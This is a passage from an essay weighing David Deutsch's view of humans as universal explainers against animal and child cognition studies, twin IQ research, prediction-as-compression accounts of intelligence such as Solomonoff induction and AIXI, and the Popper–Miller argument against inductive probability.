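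Other experiments had more mixed results. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, found that crows dropped objects into a tube of water to raise the level and reach food, choosing sinking objects over floating ones and solid objects over hollow ones. But the crows failed when they had to take the tube's width into account. Taylor's review *Folk Physics for Crows?* (2020) describes crows that learned to keep food away from a hole in a tube and then from a hole in a table. They failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the food, as if they had learned to avoid holes without understanding that things fall.

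Someone who thinks that explaining comes in degrees can call the crows' patchy performance partial understanding, while Deutsch can call it the result of rules that cover only some cases. The patchiness alone doesn't show who is right, since many adults also get simple physics wrong, for example by expecting a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. A teacher can explain the mistake to an adult, however. Taylor finds no evidence so far that these crows reason about unobservable mechanisms, but considers it too early to conclude that they can't.

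### The cat and the door handle

Patel gave Deutsch the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looked to Patel like a conjecture followed by an experiment, and therefore a limited form of creativity.

Deutsch replied that inherited programs have to work in places an animal has never seen. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a new pattern of trees every time, and its genes contain instructions for turning what it sees into suitable behaviour. The program that lets a cat jump on a branch could also let it jump on a handle. According to Deutsch, another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances, so the behaviour involves no creativity. He says that people do things that no wolf can do but that need much less sophisticated programming, such as telling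 a scary story about a wolf.

Cats also learn from their own successes. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut hungry cats in boxes with latches. Their escape times fell unevenly over many trials, which suggested that the cats were repeating accidental movements that had worked. This gives Deutsch a second way to explain how a cat could open the door without creativity.

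But Deutsch's reading is rather easy to vary. "An inherited program did it" could account for almost anything an animal does, unless he says what the program cannot do. He offers one such limit when he says that a dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of temporarily making matters worse. But he adds that evolution could have supplied this ability if dogs had needed it often enough, so a dog that backed out of the bush would not refute him. A stronger test would be to give an animal a problem unlike any its ancestors faced, prevent it from learning by reward, and see whether it found a solution that required understanding a hidden cause. The two-year-olds who put the block into the box came closer to passing such a test than the crows did.

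### Children as explainers

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who also worked on the crow experiment, studied children with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, touch it. In a 2001 study by Gopnik and colleagues, children saw block A set off the detector alone, block B fail alone, and the two together set it off twice. In another version, A worked alone three times, while B failed once and then worked alone twice. In both versions, B was on the detector three times, and the music played two of those times. But children were much more likely to call B a blicket in the second version, so they were not just counting how often a block and the music went together.

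David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik followed this in 2004 with an experiment that suits a Bayesian account. Blocks A and B set off the machine together, and then A set it off alone. If each block independently has a probability p of being a blicket, and one blicket is enough to start the machine, then

P(B is a blicket, after A and B together) = 1/(2 − p)

P(B is a blicket, after A alone as well) = p

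If 2 blocks in 12 are blickets, the probability that B is a blicket rises from 0.17 to 0.55 and then drops back to 0.17. If 10 in 12 are, it rises from 0.83 to 0.86 and returns to 0.83. Four-year-olds who had first seen that most blocks were blickets were much more likely to call B a blicket than those who had seen that few were. Someone who only criticised guesses could not rule out either that B is a blicket or that it isn't.

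In 2007, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz studied what preschool children do when evidence is ambiguous. They used a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. In one group, each child and an adult pressed both levers at once, so the child could not tell which lever raised which toy. Other children saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then offered each child the old box and a new one. Children who knew how the old box worked mostly played with the new one, while those with ambiguous evidence mostly went back to the old one.

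Even infants seem to investigate surprises. Völter and colleagues describe research in which infants under a year old tended to bang a toy car after seeing it apparently pass through a solid barrier, and to drop it after seeing it roll off an edge without falling. By contrast, *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)* found no sign that a surprising physical event made capuchins explore more.

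The blicket experiments favour Bayesian learning as an account of how children choose among possible causes. The lever and car experiments fit Popper's view that children start from a problem and then try things out, but they also fit Bayesian learning, since a Bayesian learner would choose actions that reduce its uncertainty. None of these experiments shows how a child comes up with an idea, because the possible answers were either obvious or supplied by an adult. They do little to decide between Bayesian learning and Popper's conjecture and criticism on this question, where the two accounts differ most.

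The all-or-nothing claim also implies that a child either is a universal explainer from the start or becomes one at some point. When Walker asked whether children form explanations from birth, Deutsch answered, "Don't ask me." Pinker said "pretty close". According to Taylor and colleagues, two-year-olds can act on an observed cause if they see direct contact, hear causal language or watch someone act deliberately, but they don't manage without such help until about four. This development looks gradual. Deutsch can reply that a universal program starts with little knowledge and improves as it acquires more, but then a universal program is hard to distinguish from a limited one that is growing.

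### Patel's question about literacy

Adults differ greatly in what they can explain. Patel based his question about quantum computing on the National Adult Literacy Survey. He told Deutsch that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the survey's lowest level, and so could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip.

The survey, conducted in 1992 and reported in *Adult Literacy in America* (1993) by Irwin Kirsch and colleagues, put 21 to 23 per cent of adults at the lowest level, close to Patel's figure. But many of these adults could total a deposit slip. A quarter were immigrants who may still have been learning English, 62 per cent had not finished high school, and 19 per cent had trouble seeing print. In a newer survey by the OECD, the share of American adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Differences in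 who took part may explain some of the rise, but six years is too short for the population's genes to have changed.

Deutsch says that if a problem affects 24 per cent of people, it is "definitely" software rather than hardware. That does not follow, since short sight affects at least a fifth of people and comes from the shape of the eye. His better argument is about what people want to learn and what they already know. His follower Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, while some of Deutsch's relatives who were forced to migrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than English to understand quantum computers.

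Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch's theory does not require them to choose this directly, since a child who gives up on school at eight may lack many ideas that later lessons rely on. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. This supports Deutsch's view that acquired ideas affect test scores, but it does not show that teaching could remove all differences in scores.

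### Twins raised apart

Patel's stronger evidence is that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.8, which he says is about as well as one person's scores on different days. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, depending on the test, from fewer than 50 pairs. Patel's figure is near the top of that range, and his comparison slightly overstates how similar the twins are, because one person's scores on a good test usually correlate at about 0.9. Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant reanalysed published pairs in 2025 and found an average difference of about 6 IQ points between twins with similar schooling, but about 15 between twins with very different schooling. The second group was small, and ability may affect how long people stay in school.

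Patel also said that skull size correlates with IQ at 0.3. Recent brain-scan studies mostly find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.25 between brain volume and IQ. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for 0.24², or about 6 per cent, of the variation in scores.

Deutsch answers that correlations are everywhere and that twin researchers cannot control for every possible cause. Parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. In his dialogue with Pinker, he gives appearance as an example, since people treat good-looking children differently. Pinker agrees that heritability does not show how genes have their effect. Genes might, for instance, lead a child to spend more time in libraries.

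Researchers have partly tested the idea about appearance. Nancy Segal compared the personalities of 23 pairs of unrelated people who looked alike and found hardly any similarity, though she did not test IQ. In a 2018 study of about 270,000 people, Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that the genes associated with intelligence tend to be active in the brain. Given both results, appearance is unlikely to be the main cause. Deutsch's general warning about correlations is also weak here, because a Swedish study of separated twins found a similar figure, 0.78.

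Deutsch has a better reply, which he mentioned to Patel in passing, that software can be genetic too. Genes might give a child inborn interests or ways of thinking that the child could later change. Twin studies cannot distinguish this from faster or more reliable hardware. But if Deutsch relies on this reply, he can no longer attribute the differences only to ideas people acquire after birth.

Deutsch also conceded more than he had to when Walker asked whether the heritability of behaviour constrains the theory of universal explainers. He replied, "It would if it was true." But heritability, as Pinker explained, measures how far genetic differences account for differences within a group. It doesn't measure what any member could eventually understand. Everyone could be a universal explainer even if inherited differences in speed and memory produced most of the differences in IQ. The twin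 studies are therefore evidence against Deutsch's claim about hardware, but they don't refute his claim about universality.

Evidence against universality would have to come from people who wanted to understand an explanation, had good teachers, and still failed after years of trying, even with aids for memory and speed. Deutsch could always reply that they lacked some prerequisite idea, but that would be convincing only if he or a teacher identified the idea and showed that these people understood the explanation after learning it.

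## The rival account of intelligence as prediction and compression

On the prediction view, intelligence comes in degrees. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter argues that because some agents (things that observe and act) are more intelligent than others, researchers should look for a measure of intelligence instead of a yes-or-no definition. He and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had already proposed such a measure, based on a mathematical link between predicting data and compressing them.

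### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Compressing a file means rewriting it in fewer bits so that a receiver can still recover it exactly. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. A symbol with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to this limit. Suppose a predictor gives the three symbols of a short message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The coder takes the line from 0 to 1 and divides it into stretches, one for each symbol that might come first, each as long as that symbol's probability. It keeps the stretch for the symbol that does come first, divides that stretch in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The final stretch has a length of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. To pick it out, the coder needs a binary fraction of about

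−log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/8) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits

plus one or two bits for rounding. The receiver runs the same predictor, divides the line in the same way and reads off the symbols. A better predictor would have given these symbols higher probabilities, so the code would have been shorter.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding "a" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding "b" makes it 4 bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns "a" eight times the probability of "b". The loss that developers minimise when they train a language model is the code length per token, measured in units of about 1.44 bits, so training the model to predict also trains it to compress.

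Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. In their detailed results, Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of greyscale image patches to 48 per cent of its size (the abstract gives 43.4) and a gigabyte of recorded speech to 21 per cent (the abstract gives 16.4). PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. A far smaller network trained only on Wikipedia compressed other Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the images.

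Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures leave out the model, which the receiver needs for decoding. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so sending one gigabyte of images together with the model would take about 140 times the images' original size. The model's size would matter much less if many terabytes were sent. The sender and receiver could also train identical networks from scratch as the data arrive, and would then need to share only a short training program. The early data would compress poorly, because the networks would not yet predict them well.

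### Solomonoff induction

Any predictor can be used to compress data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that is, in a sense, the best possible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces part of the idea to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that people should keep every theory that explains an observation equally well. With that rule alone, nobody could tell the time from a watch, because for any time of day some theory fits the position of the hands. Solomonoff kept every theory but gave the shorter ones more weight.

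He treated a theory as a computer program that prints data. If x is the data so far, its total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The weight of a program is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next symbol is a is then

P(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

where xa is the data followed by a. Another version of the theory uses programs that print probabilities, so that it also covers random processes.

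Solomonoff considered data generated by a computable process whose shortest program has K bits. He proved that the squared errors in his probabilities, summed over every prediction, stay below about 0.69 × K however long the data run, so the errors must eventually become tiny. This holds even if the process isn't known in advance, as long as the same process continues.

### How length makes the choice

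Suppose the data so far are 0101, and consider two programs that fit them. One, "alternate for ever", takes 5 bits. The other, "alternate eight times, then print zeros", takes 15 bits and prints 01010101 followed by zeros. Their weights are

alternate for ever: 2⁻⁵ = 1/32

alternate eight times, then print zeros: 2⁻¹⁵ = 1/32,768

ratio: 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Both programs print 0 as the ninth digit, so their outputs first differ at the tenth. If they were the only two programs, Solomonoff's method would give a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent, that the tenth digit is 1.

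Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the shorter one ranks higher only because the other is ten bits longer. No one found a fault in the longer program or asked what was producing the digits. If the tenth digit turns out to be 0, the shorter program is eliminated, which is refutation much as Popper described it. But this is the only kind of criticism in the method. It has no counterpart to Galileo's argument about the two stones, or to the objection that a theory fails to solve its problem.

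Suppose the digits record a lamp on a timer that stops after eight changes. Someone who understood the timer would choose the longer program. As with the calendar, a defender of the prediction view can answer that other data, such as the timer's manual, would correct the forecast. The method then depends on having a great deal of data from outside the problem.

Program length also depends on the programming language. A language could have a 5-bit command for eight alternations followed by zeros, and need 15 bits for endless alternation. The odds would then be 1,024 to 1 the other way. For any two general-purpose languages, a translator of fixed length c can turn programs in one into programs in the other, so the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most about c bits. This difference hardly matters for a million digits of patterned data, but it can decide which hypothesis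 is favoured when there are only four digits, since even a small translator is likely to be longer than ten bits. The choice of language therefore brings in background assumptions, and Solomonoff's formula provides no way to criticise them.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

A predictor only predicts. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that uses Solomonoff's weights to decide what to do. At each moment it takes the action

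aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The present cycle is k and the last one is m. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. The letter q stands for any program that, given the agent's actions, prints exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those already received. Its length in bits is ℓ(q).

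The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum gives each possible future a weight, as Solomonoff's method would. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The sums that average over what the environment might do alternate with maxima that choose the best action at each step, much as a chess program looks ahead. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest result.

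Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to score any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ includes the agent's goal, because it determines the rewards. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

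Simple environments count for far more than complex ones. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in an environment of 5 bits adds 0.9/32, or about 0.028, to its score. One that earns the full reward in an environment of 15 bits adds only 0.00003. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, therefore scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that just keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but suggest that we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

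The language problem also affects these scores. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) reports his proof that, for any environment, there is a reference machine (in effect, a programming language) that makes the scores depend almost entirely on that environment. With a machine chosen to favour chess, Deep Blue would score very well. Legg and Hutter suggest using the smallest possible reference machine. This would exclude the most blatant choices, but it is a convention that still needs an argument to show that it measures intelligence.

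### What practical systems do instead

Nobody can compute K, M or AIXI's choices exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest for some data, a person would have to know what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs run for ever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Researchers can find shorter programs, but they can't in general tell whether they have found the shortest one.

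One remedy is to count running time as well as length. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so a program that is 10 bits longer but 1,024 times faster scores the same. Another is to consider fewer programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built an approximation of AIXI that considers only one family of simple predictive models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a small version of Pac-Man and a simplified poker without being given the rules. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes a third remedy, which is to train neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs in the hope that they will learn to predict as Solomonoff's formula would. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls approximations of AIXI impractical, but uses them to argue that intelligence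 is a continuous quantity that grows with computing power and data.

Ordinary language models also fit this picture loosely. If the training data come from many different processes, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is a weighted mixture of them, like Solomonoff's but with weights set by how common each process is. Real training only gets near that minimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this matters. If a predictor's expected total code length is within η bits of the minimum, its total squared error on a process of weight w is at most

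1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η = 0.01, this is about 5.8 for a process of weight 1/32, but about 376 for one of weight 1/32,768. The weighted average of the extra error over all processes is only of the order of η. A predictor can therefore go badly wrong after a rare opening sequence while its average error barely increases, and Li and Teng prove that the worst case can be this bad.

They suggest this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly in unusual situations. The result is a theorem about what can happen, not a measurement of any model. It still matters for Deutsch's theory because new explanations are often needed where past data offer little guidance.

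The same concern applies to choosing only the simplest model. Solomonoff's mixture keeps the "then print zeros" program at a low weight, so it can switch to that program if the tenth digit is 0. A system that had kept only "alternate for ever" would have no other program to switch to. Elton cites a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that a model needs information beyond what its past data required to handle new situations.

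### The case that prediction brings understanding

The best-known argument that good prediction requires understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who made it in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the murderer, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a system has to understand the story to predict that word well.

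If there are six suspects, a predictor given only their names assigns each a probability of 1/6, so its loss on the murderer's name is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A predictor that works out the solution and gives the right name a probability of 95 per cent has a loss of only 0.07 bits. Solving the crime therefore lowers the loss. Simpler tricks, such as giving the obvious suspect a lower probability, could also achieve part of that 2.5-bit reduction. But once a system has exhausted these tricks, it can improve further only by using the clues, and this is the strength of Sutskever's argument.

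A follower of Deutsch can reply that the novelist had already created the explanation, so the predictor only has to recover it. The case for compression is stronger when nobody wrote the data. Suppose a program encodes 300 recorded positions of Uranus using Newton's law and the known planets, and the errors take 2 extra bits each to record, or 600 bits in all. Adding an unseen planet to the program might take 150 bits for its mass and orbit and remove nearly all of those 600 bits. A search for the shortest program would then include Neptune because doing so saves about 450 bits, even though the search selects only for length.

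Mercury's orbit is a harder case for the prediction view. The shortest correction was Asaph Hall's slight change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. It takes about 30 bits, far fewer than adding Vulcan and probably fewer than rewriting the program for general relativity. On the data for Mercury alone, compression would favour an exponent that nobody could explain. Data on the Moon would have ruled it out, but Einstein did not need them to see that an unexplained exponent was a poor theory of gravity.

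Replying to Searle's Chinese room, Legg and Hutter argue that if understanding improves an agent's performance in some environment, then Υ already measures it in part. If understanding never makes a measurable difference, they do not see how anyone could define it. Deutsch can accept the first claim, because he thinks explanations make an enormous difference to what people can do. The dispute is then about how a system could come to perform so well.

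Some neuroscientists believe that the brain works by prediction, a theory called predictive processing. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a model of the visual cortex in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return. After training on natural scenes, some of its units responded more to short bars than to long ones, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Karl Friston extended the idea to action, arguing that an animal can reduce its errors either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Critics object that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room. Defenders answer that animals have inborn expectations, such as being fed, which a dark room would violate. The evidence for predictive processing is strongest in perception and movement. Deutsch is concerned with how people create theories,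 so his account could be true even if the brain handles both perception and movement by prediction.

### What an oracle would contain

Deutsch denies that compression amounts to understanding. In Chapter 1 of *The Fabric of Reality*, he imagines memorising a formula for the positions of the planets. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the astronomical archives do, but in his view it expresses no more understanding of why the planets move as they do. The extreme case is his oracle, the alien device that predicts the result of every experiment. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the right result to anyone who carries out the experiment. People have still had to think of theories, even though this oracle has always been available.

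A defender of the prediction view should ask how Deutsch's oracle works. It can't store a list of answers, because experiments that differ in 300 yes-or-no details number 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An oracle of any reasonable size has to calculate its answers from something much shorter, and the laws of physics are the shortest thing known that would work. A short program that predicts everything must therefore contain those laws in some form, so the oracle is full of explanatory knowledge, but Deutsch's thought experiment doesn't allow anyone to look inside it.

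This reply is persuasive about the oracle's contents, but the phrase "in some form" obscures a difficulty. Physicists can derive the same orbits from forces or from a principle about whole paths, so different accounts of what exists can give identical predictions. The shortest program would also be very hard to read, because its bits would look like noise. Any simple pattern in them could be used to write a shorter program. Engineers who opened the oracle would have to guess what the program meant and test their guesses, as physicists do with nature.

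However, an agent could use the oracle for planning without reading it. AIXI's formula amounts to querying the oracle about every possible course of action and taking the best. If a working spaceship earned the highest reward, AIXI would build one without anyone explaining anything to it. Deutsch's argument therefore fails against an agent with unlimited computing power, but it still has force against any machine that people could build, because such a machine could not query the oracle about every possible design.

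Deutsch (2016) says in a footnote to his paper on experimental tests that strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist, because a testable theory must at least explain which other factors could spoil the test. Supporters of the prediction view can take this to mean that a machine which predicts everything has many explanations. Deutsch could answer that the explanations may belong to the people who decide what to ask the machine and how to describe the experiment to it.

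### Zenil's test of abstraction and prediction

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have tried to turn the compression account into a practical test, SuperARC. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the first version, and the team later published its method and results in Nature Communications. Zenil discussed both in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He defines superintelligence as a flawless ability to abstract the key features of data and to predict whatever is predictable. He calls compression "the history of science" because astronomers replaced long records of the sky with short models.

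In the test, systems continue or generate short sequences and work backwards from a sequence to a program that could have produced it. For 0101, a program that prints "0101" reproduces the data but does not predict the next digit. A program that alternates 0 and 1 for ever does both. The test therefore favours short programs that can also predict, and it does not rely on questions that people find natural.

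The researchers tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's models. According to King's College London, the models generally failed to get beyond trivial "print" answers, and their scores tended to cluster around the same level, far from what the team would count as general intelligence. Newer versions sometimes did worse than their predecessors. Zenil attributes this to developers tuning their models for tests based on human abilities.

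That is possible, but the decline may have other causes. A print statement is a correct answer to a request for a program that produces a sequence, so a model trained to give users direct answers might offer one more often. Arbitrary short sequences are also rare in ordinary text, and Li and Teng's theorem allows a predictor that is good on average to do badly on rare sequences. The team also recommends combining networks with symbolic methods such as its own Block Decomposition Method, which estimates how compressible data are, so its test favours the kind of system it wants to build.

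The psychologist Gary Marcus took the 2025 results as evidence that language models are not moving towards real intelligence. Zenil's view had softened by June 2026. He told Nautilus that the researchers who expect intelligence from pattern matching and more data were "more right" than he had believed. He said that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning, but that many recent systems use symbolic tools as well, which makes it hard to tell what the language model contributes.

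The low scores count against the claim that these language models had become good general approximations of Solomonoff induction. They are weaker evidence about whether the models can explain, because a system could get full marks by answering that the digits alternate forever without being able to explain why they do.

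## Whether data can yield or support a new theory

Arguments about induction often confuse the question of where a new theory comes from with the question of whether evidence can make it more probable. Anyone who predicts that the digits 0101 will go on alternating has both thought of a rule and trusted it. Many Bayesians agree with Popper that scientists guess their theories, but think that evidence makes some of the guesses probable. Deutsch denies both that data can yield a theory and that they can make one probable.

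### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume asked what entitles people to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. The Sun has risen every day so far, but it could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction, so logic alone does not justify the expectation. Experience doesn't justify it either, because anyone who argues that such expectations have usually worked is assuming that what worked before will go on working, which is the point in question. Hume concluded that people form these expectations from habit.

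Popper accepted Hume's argument and denied that science needs induction. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white by ordinary deduction, though no number of white swans can prove it. On this view, people who seem to generalise from repeated cases are relying on a theory they already hold. A chemist needs very few samples of bismuth to state its melting point, because chemists already think that samples of a pure element melt at the same temperature. Astronomers also expect the Sun to die one day, as Habaraduwa points out, although nobody has ever seen it die.

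This explains how scientists eliminate theories, but an engineer also has to rely on one that has survived. Popper said it is reasonable to act on the best-tested theory, though nothing guarantees that it will succeed. Critics such as the philosopher Wesley Salmon replied that past test results are no guide to the future unless Popper accepts some form of induction. Deutsch gives a better answer in *The Fabric of Reality*. Suppose someone suggests that one particular person who steps off a tall tower tomorrow won't fall. This fits every past observation, but it adds an unexplained exception to the ordinary theory of gravity, so it is already a worse explanation. Hume could still ask why the better explanation is safer to act on, and Deutsch has no proof that it is.

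### The Popper–Miller theorem

Bayesians hope to answer Hume with degrees of probability. They commonly measure the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h by the change in its probability:

s(h | e) = P(h | e) − P(h)

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, tried to show that none of this support reaches what h says beyond e. (David Miller is a philosopher who worked closely with Popper.)

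Suppose a bag holds ten coins. Two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and six are ordinary. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. Let h be "this coin has two heads" and e be "the first toss lands heads". Then

P(h) = 0.2

P(e) = 0.2 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.5

P(h | e) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

so e raises the probability of h by 0.2.

Popper and Miller split h into "h or e" and "h or not-e". Together these are equivalent to h, because either e or not-e must be false, and the statement containing the false one can be true only if h is. Since "h or e" follows from e, they took "h or not-e" to be everything in h that goes beyond e. It is the weakest statement that gives h when added to "h or e". In the example, "h or not-e" means that if the first toss lands heads, the coin has two heads.

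Learning e makes "h or e" certain, so its probability rises by 1 − P(h or e). The statement "h or not-e" is false only if e is true and h is false, so before the toss

P(h or not-e) = 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h | e))

After the toss, "not-e" is no longer possible, so the probability of "h or not-e" is simply P(h | e). The change is therefore

P(h | e) − 1 + P(e)(1 − P(h | e)) = −(1 − P(e))(1 − P(h | e))

Learning e lowers the probability of "h or not-e", unless e was already certain or makes h certain, in which case the probability stays the same. The changes in the probabilities of "h or e" and "h or not-e" add up to the total support for h, because the two statements cannot both be false and so P(h) always equals the sum of their probabilities minus 1.

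| Statement | Before the toss | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h or e | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| h or not-e | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| h | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The result holds for any hypothesis, any evidence and any starting probabilities. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive. Evidence supports the part of a hypothesis that the evidence entails, and it counts against the rest.

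### The Bayesian replies

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over what the two parts mean. Richard Jeffrey and I. J. Good replied in letters to *Nature* in 1984, and Michael Redhead did so in *On the impossibility of inductive probability* (1985). The main Bayesian reply is that "h or not-e" is not the part of h that goes beyond e.

The bag of coins shows why. If the coin has two heads, the second toss will also land heads. This prediction goes beyond the first toss, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7. But it follows only from "h or e" and "h or not-e" together, so neither part alone contains it. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, most consequences of a hypothesis are like this, which is why philosophers have almost uniformly rejected Popper and Miller's description of the excess content.

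In 1987 Popper and Miller accepted examples of this kind but denied that they mattered, arguing that nobody had found positive support between statements that share no consequence. "The first toss lands heads" and "the second toss lands heads" do share one, since both entail that at least one of the two tosses lands heads. But almost any two statements share a consequence of this sort, namely that one or the other is true, and this gives a gambler no reason to ignore the first toss when betting on the second. Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to define the excess content better. That challenge is fair, but their own definition would still be wrong even if nobody offered a better one.

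Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, criticised the idea that the other half of the split measures deductive support. A toss of heads refutes the hypothesis that the coin has two tails, but it still raises the probability of "the coin has two tails or the first toss lands heads" from 0.7 to 1. On this measure, the refuted hypothesis would have received "deductive support" of 0.3.

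Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, compares two people who consider the same h and e but start from different probabilities:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.7 → 0.6 |
| h or e | 0.7 → 1 | 0.9 → 1 |
| h or not-e | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.6 |

The logical relations between h and e are the same for both people, and the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2 for both. Yet e supports h for one person and counts against it for the other. The difference must come from how much the probability of "h or e" rises, so the size of that rise cannot depend on deductive relations alone. Eells grants that e guarantees "h or e", but says that how much anyone learns from this depends on how probable "h or e" was before.

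These replies defeat the claim that evidence cannot support a prediction about unobserved cases, but they don't solve Hume's problem. The probability of a second head rose to 0.7 because the gambler knew what was in the bag. Someone who gives every possible sequence of twenty tosses the same probability will, after nineteen heads, still put the probability of a twentieth at one half. Someone who instead considers every bias of the coin equally probable will put it at 20/21, about 95 per cent. Both obey the rules of probability. The prior connects past tosses to future ones, and Bayes' rule does not specify which prior to have.

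### Deutsch and Leonardis on the theorem

Deutsch still thinks the theorem is important. He has worked on it for years with Matjaž Leonardis, whose research, according to Foresight Institute's *Matjaz Leonardis*, questions the usual interpretation of Bayesian updating. While he and Leonardis were still writing the paper, Deutsch described their approach to the physicist Sean Carroll in the Mindscape podcast episode *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*.

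If a theory is true, so are all its consequences, but evidence can make a theory more probable and one of its consequences less probable. Deutsch adapts an example from psychology about a fictional woman called Linda. Evidence that Linda works in a bank supports the theory that she is a banker and a feminist, but it may be evidence against her being a feminist, which the theory implies. Suppose that of 100 women who fit her description, 5 are feminist bankers, 15 are other bankers, 55 are other feminists and 25 are neither. Learning that Linda is a banker raises the probability of "banker and feminist" from 5 to 25 per cent, but lowers that of "feminist" from 60 to 25 per cent.

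Carroll objected that the evidence also makes "banker and not a feminist" more probable, so he saw no reason to become more confident that she was a feminist. Deutsch replied that the credences (degrees of belief) for "feminist" and "not a feminist" had both increased. They can't both increase, because they must add up to 1, and his reply also contradicts his own example. The example is sound, but a Bayesian can accept it and calculate the probability of each consequence separately. Deutsch says that the consequences whose probability rises most are those that nearly restate the evidence, and that most of the others become less probable. In the bag example, though, the probability of the prediction about the second toss rises as much as that of the hypothesis.

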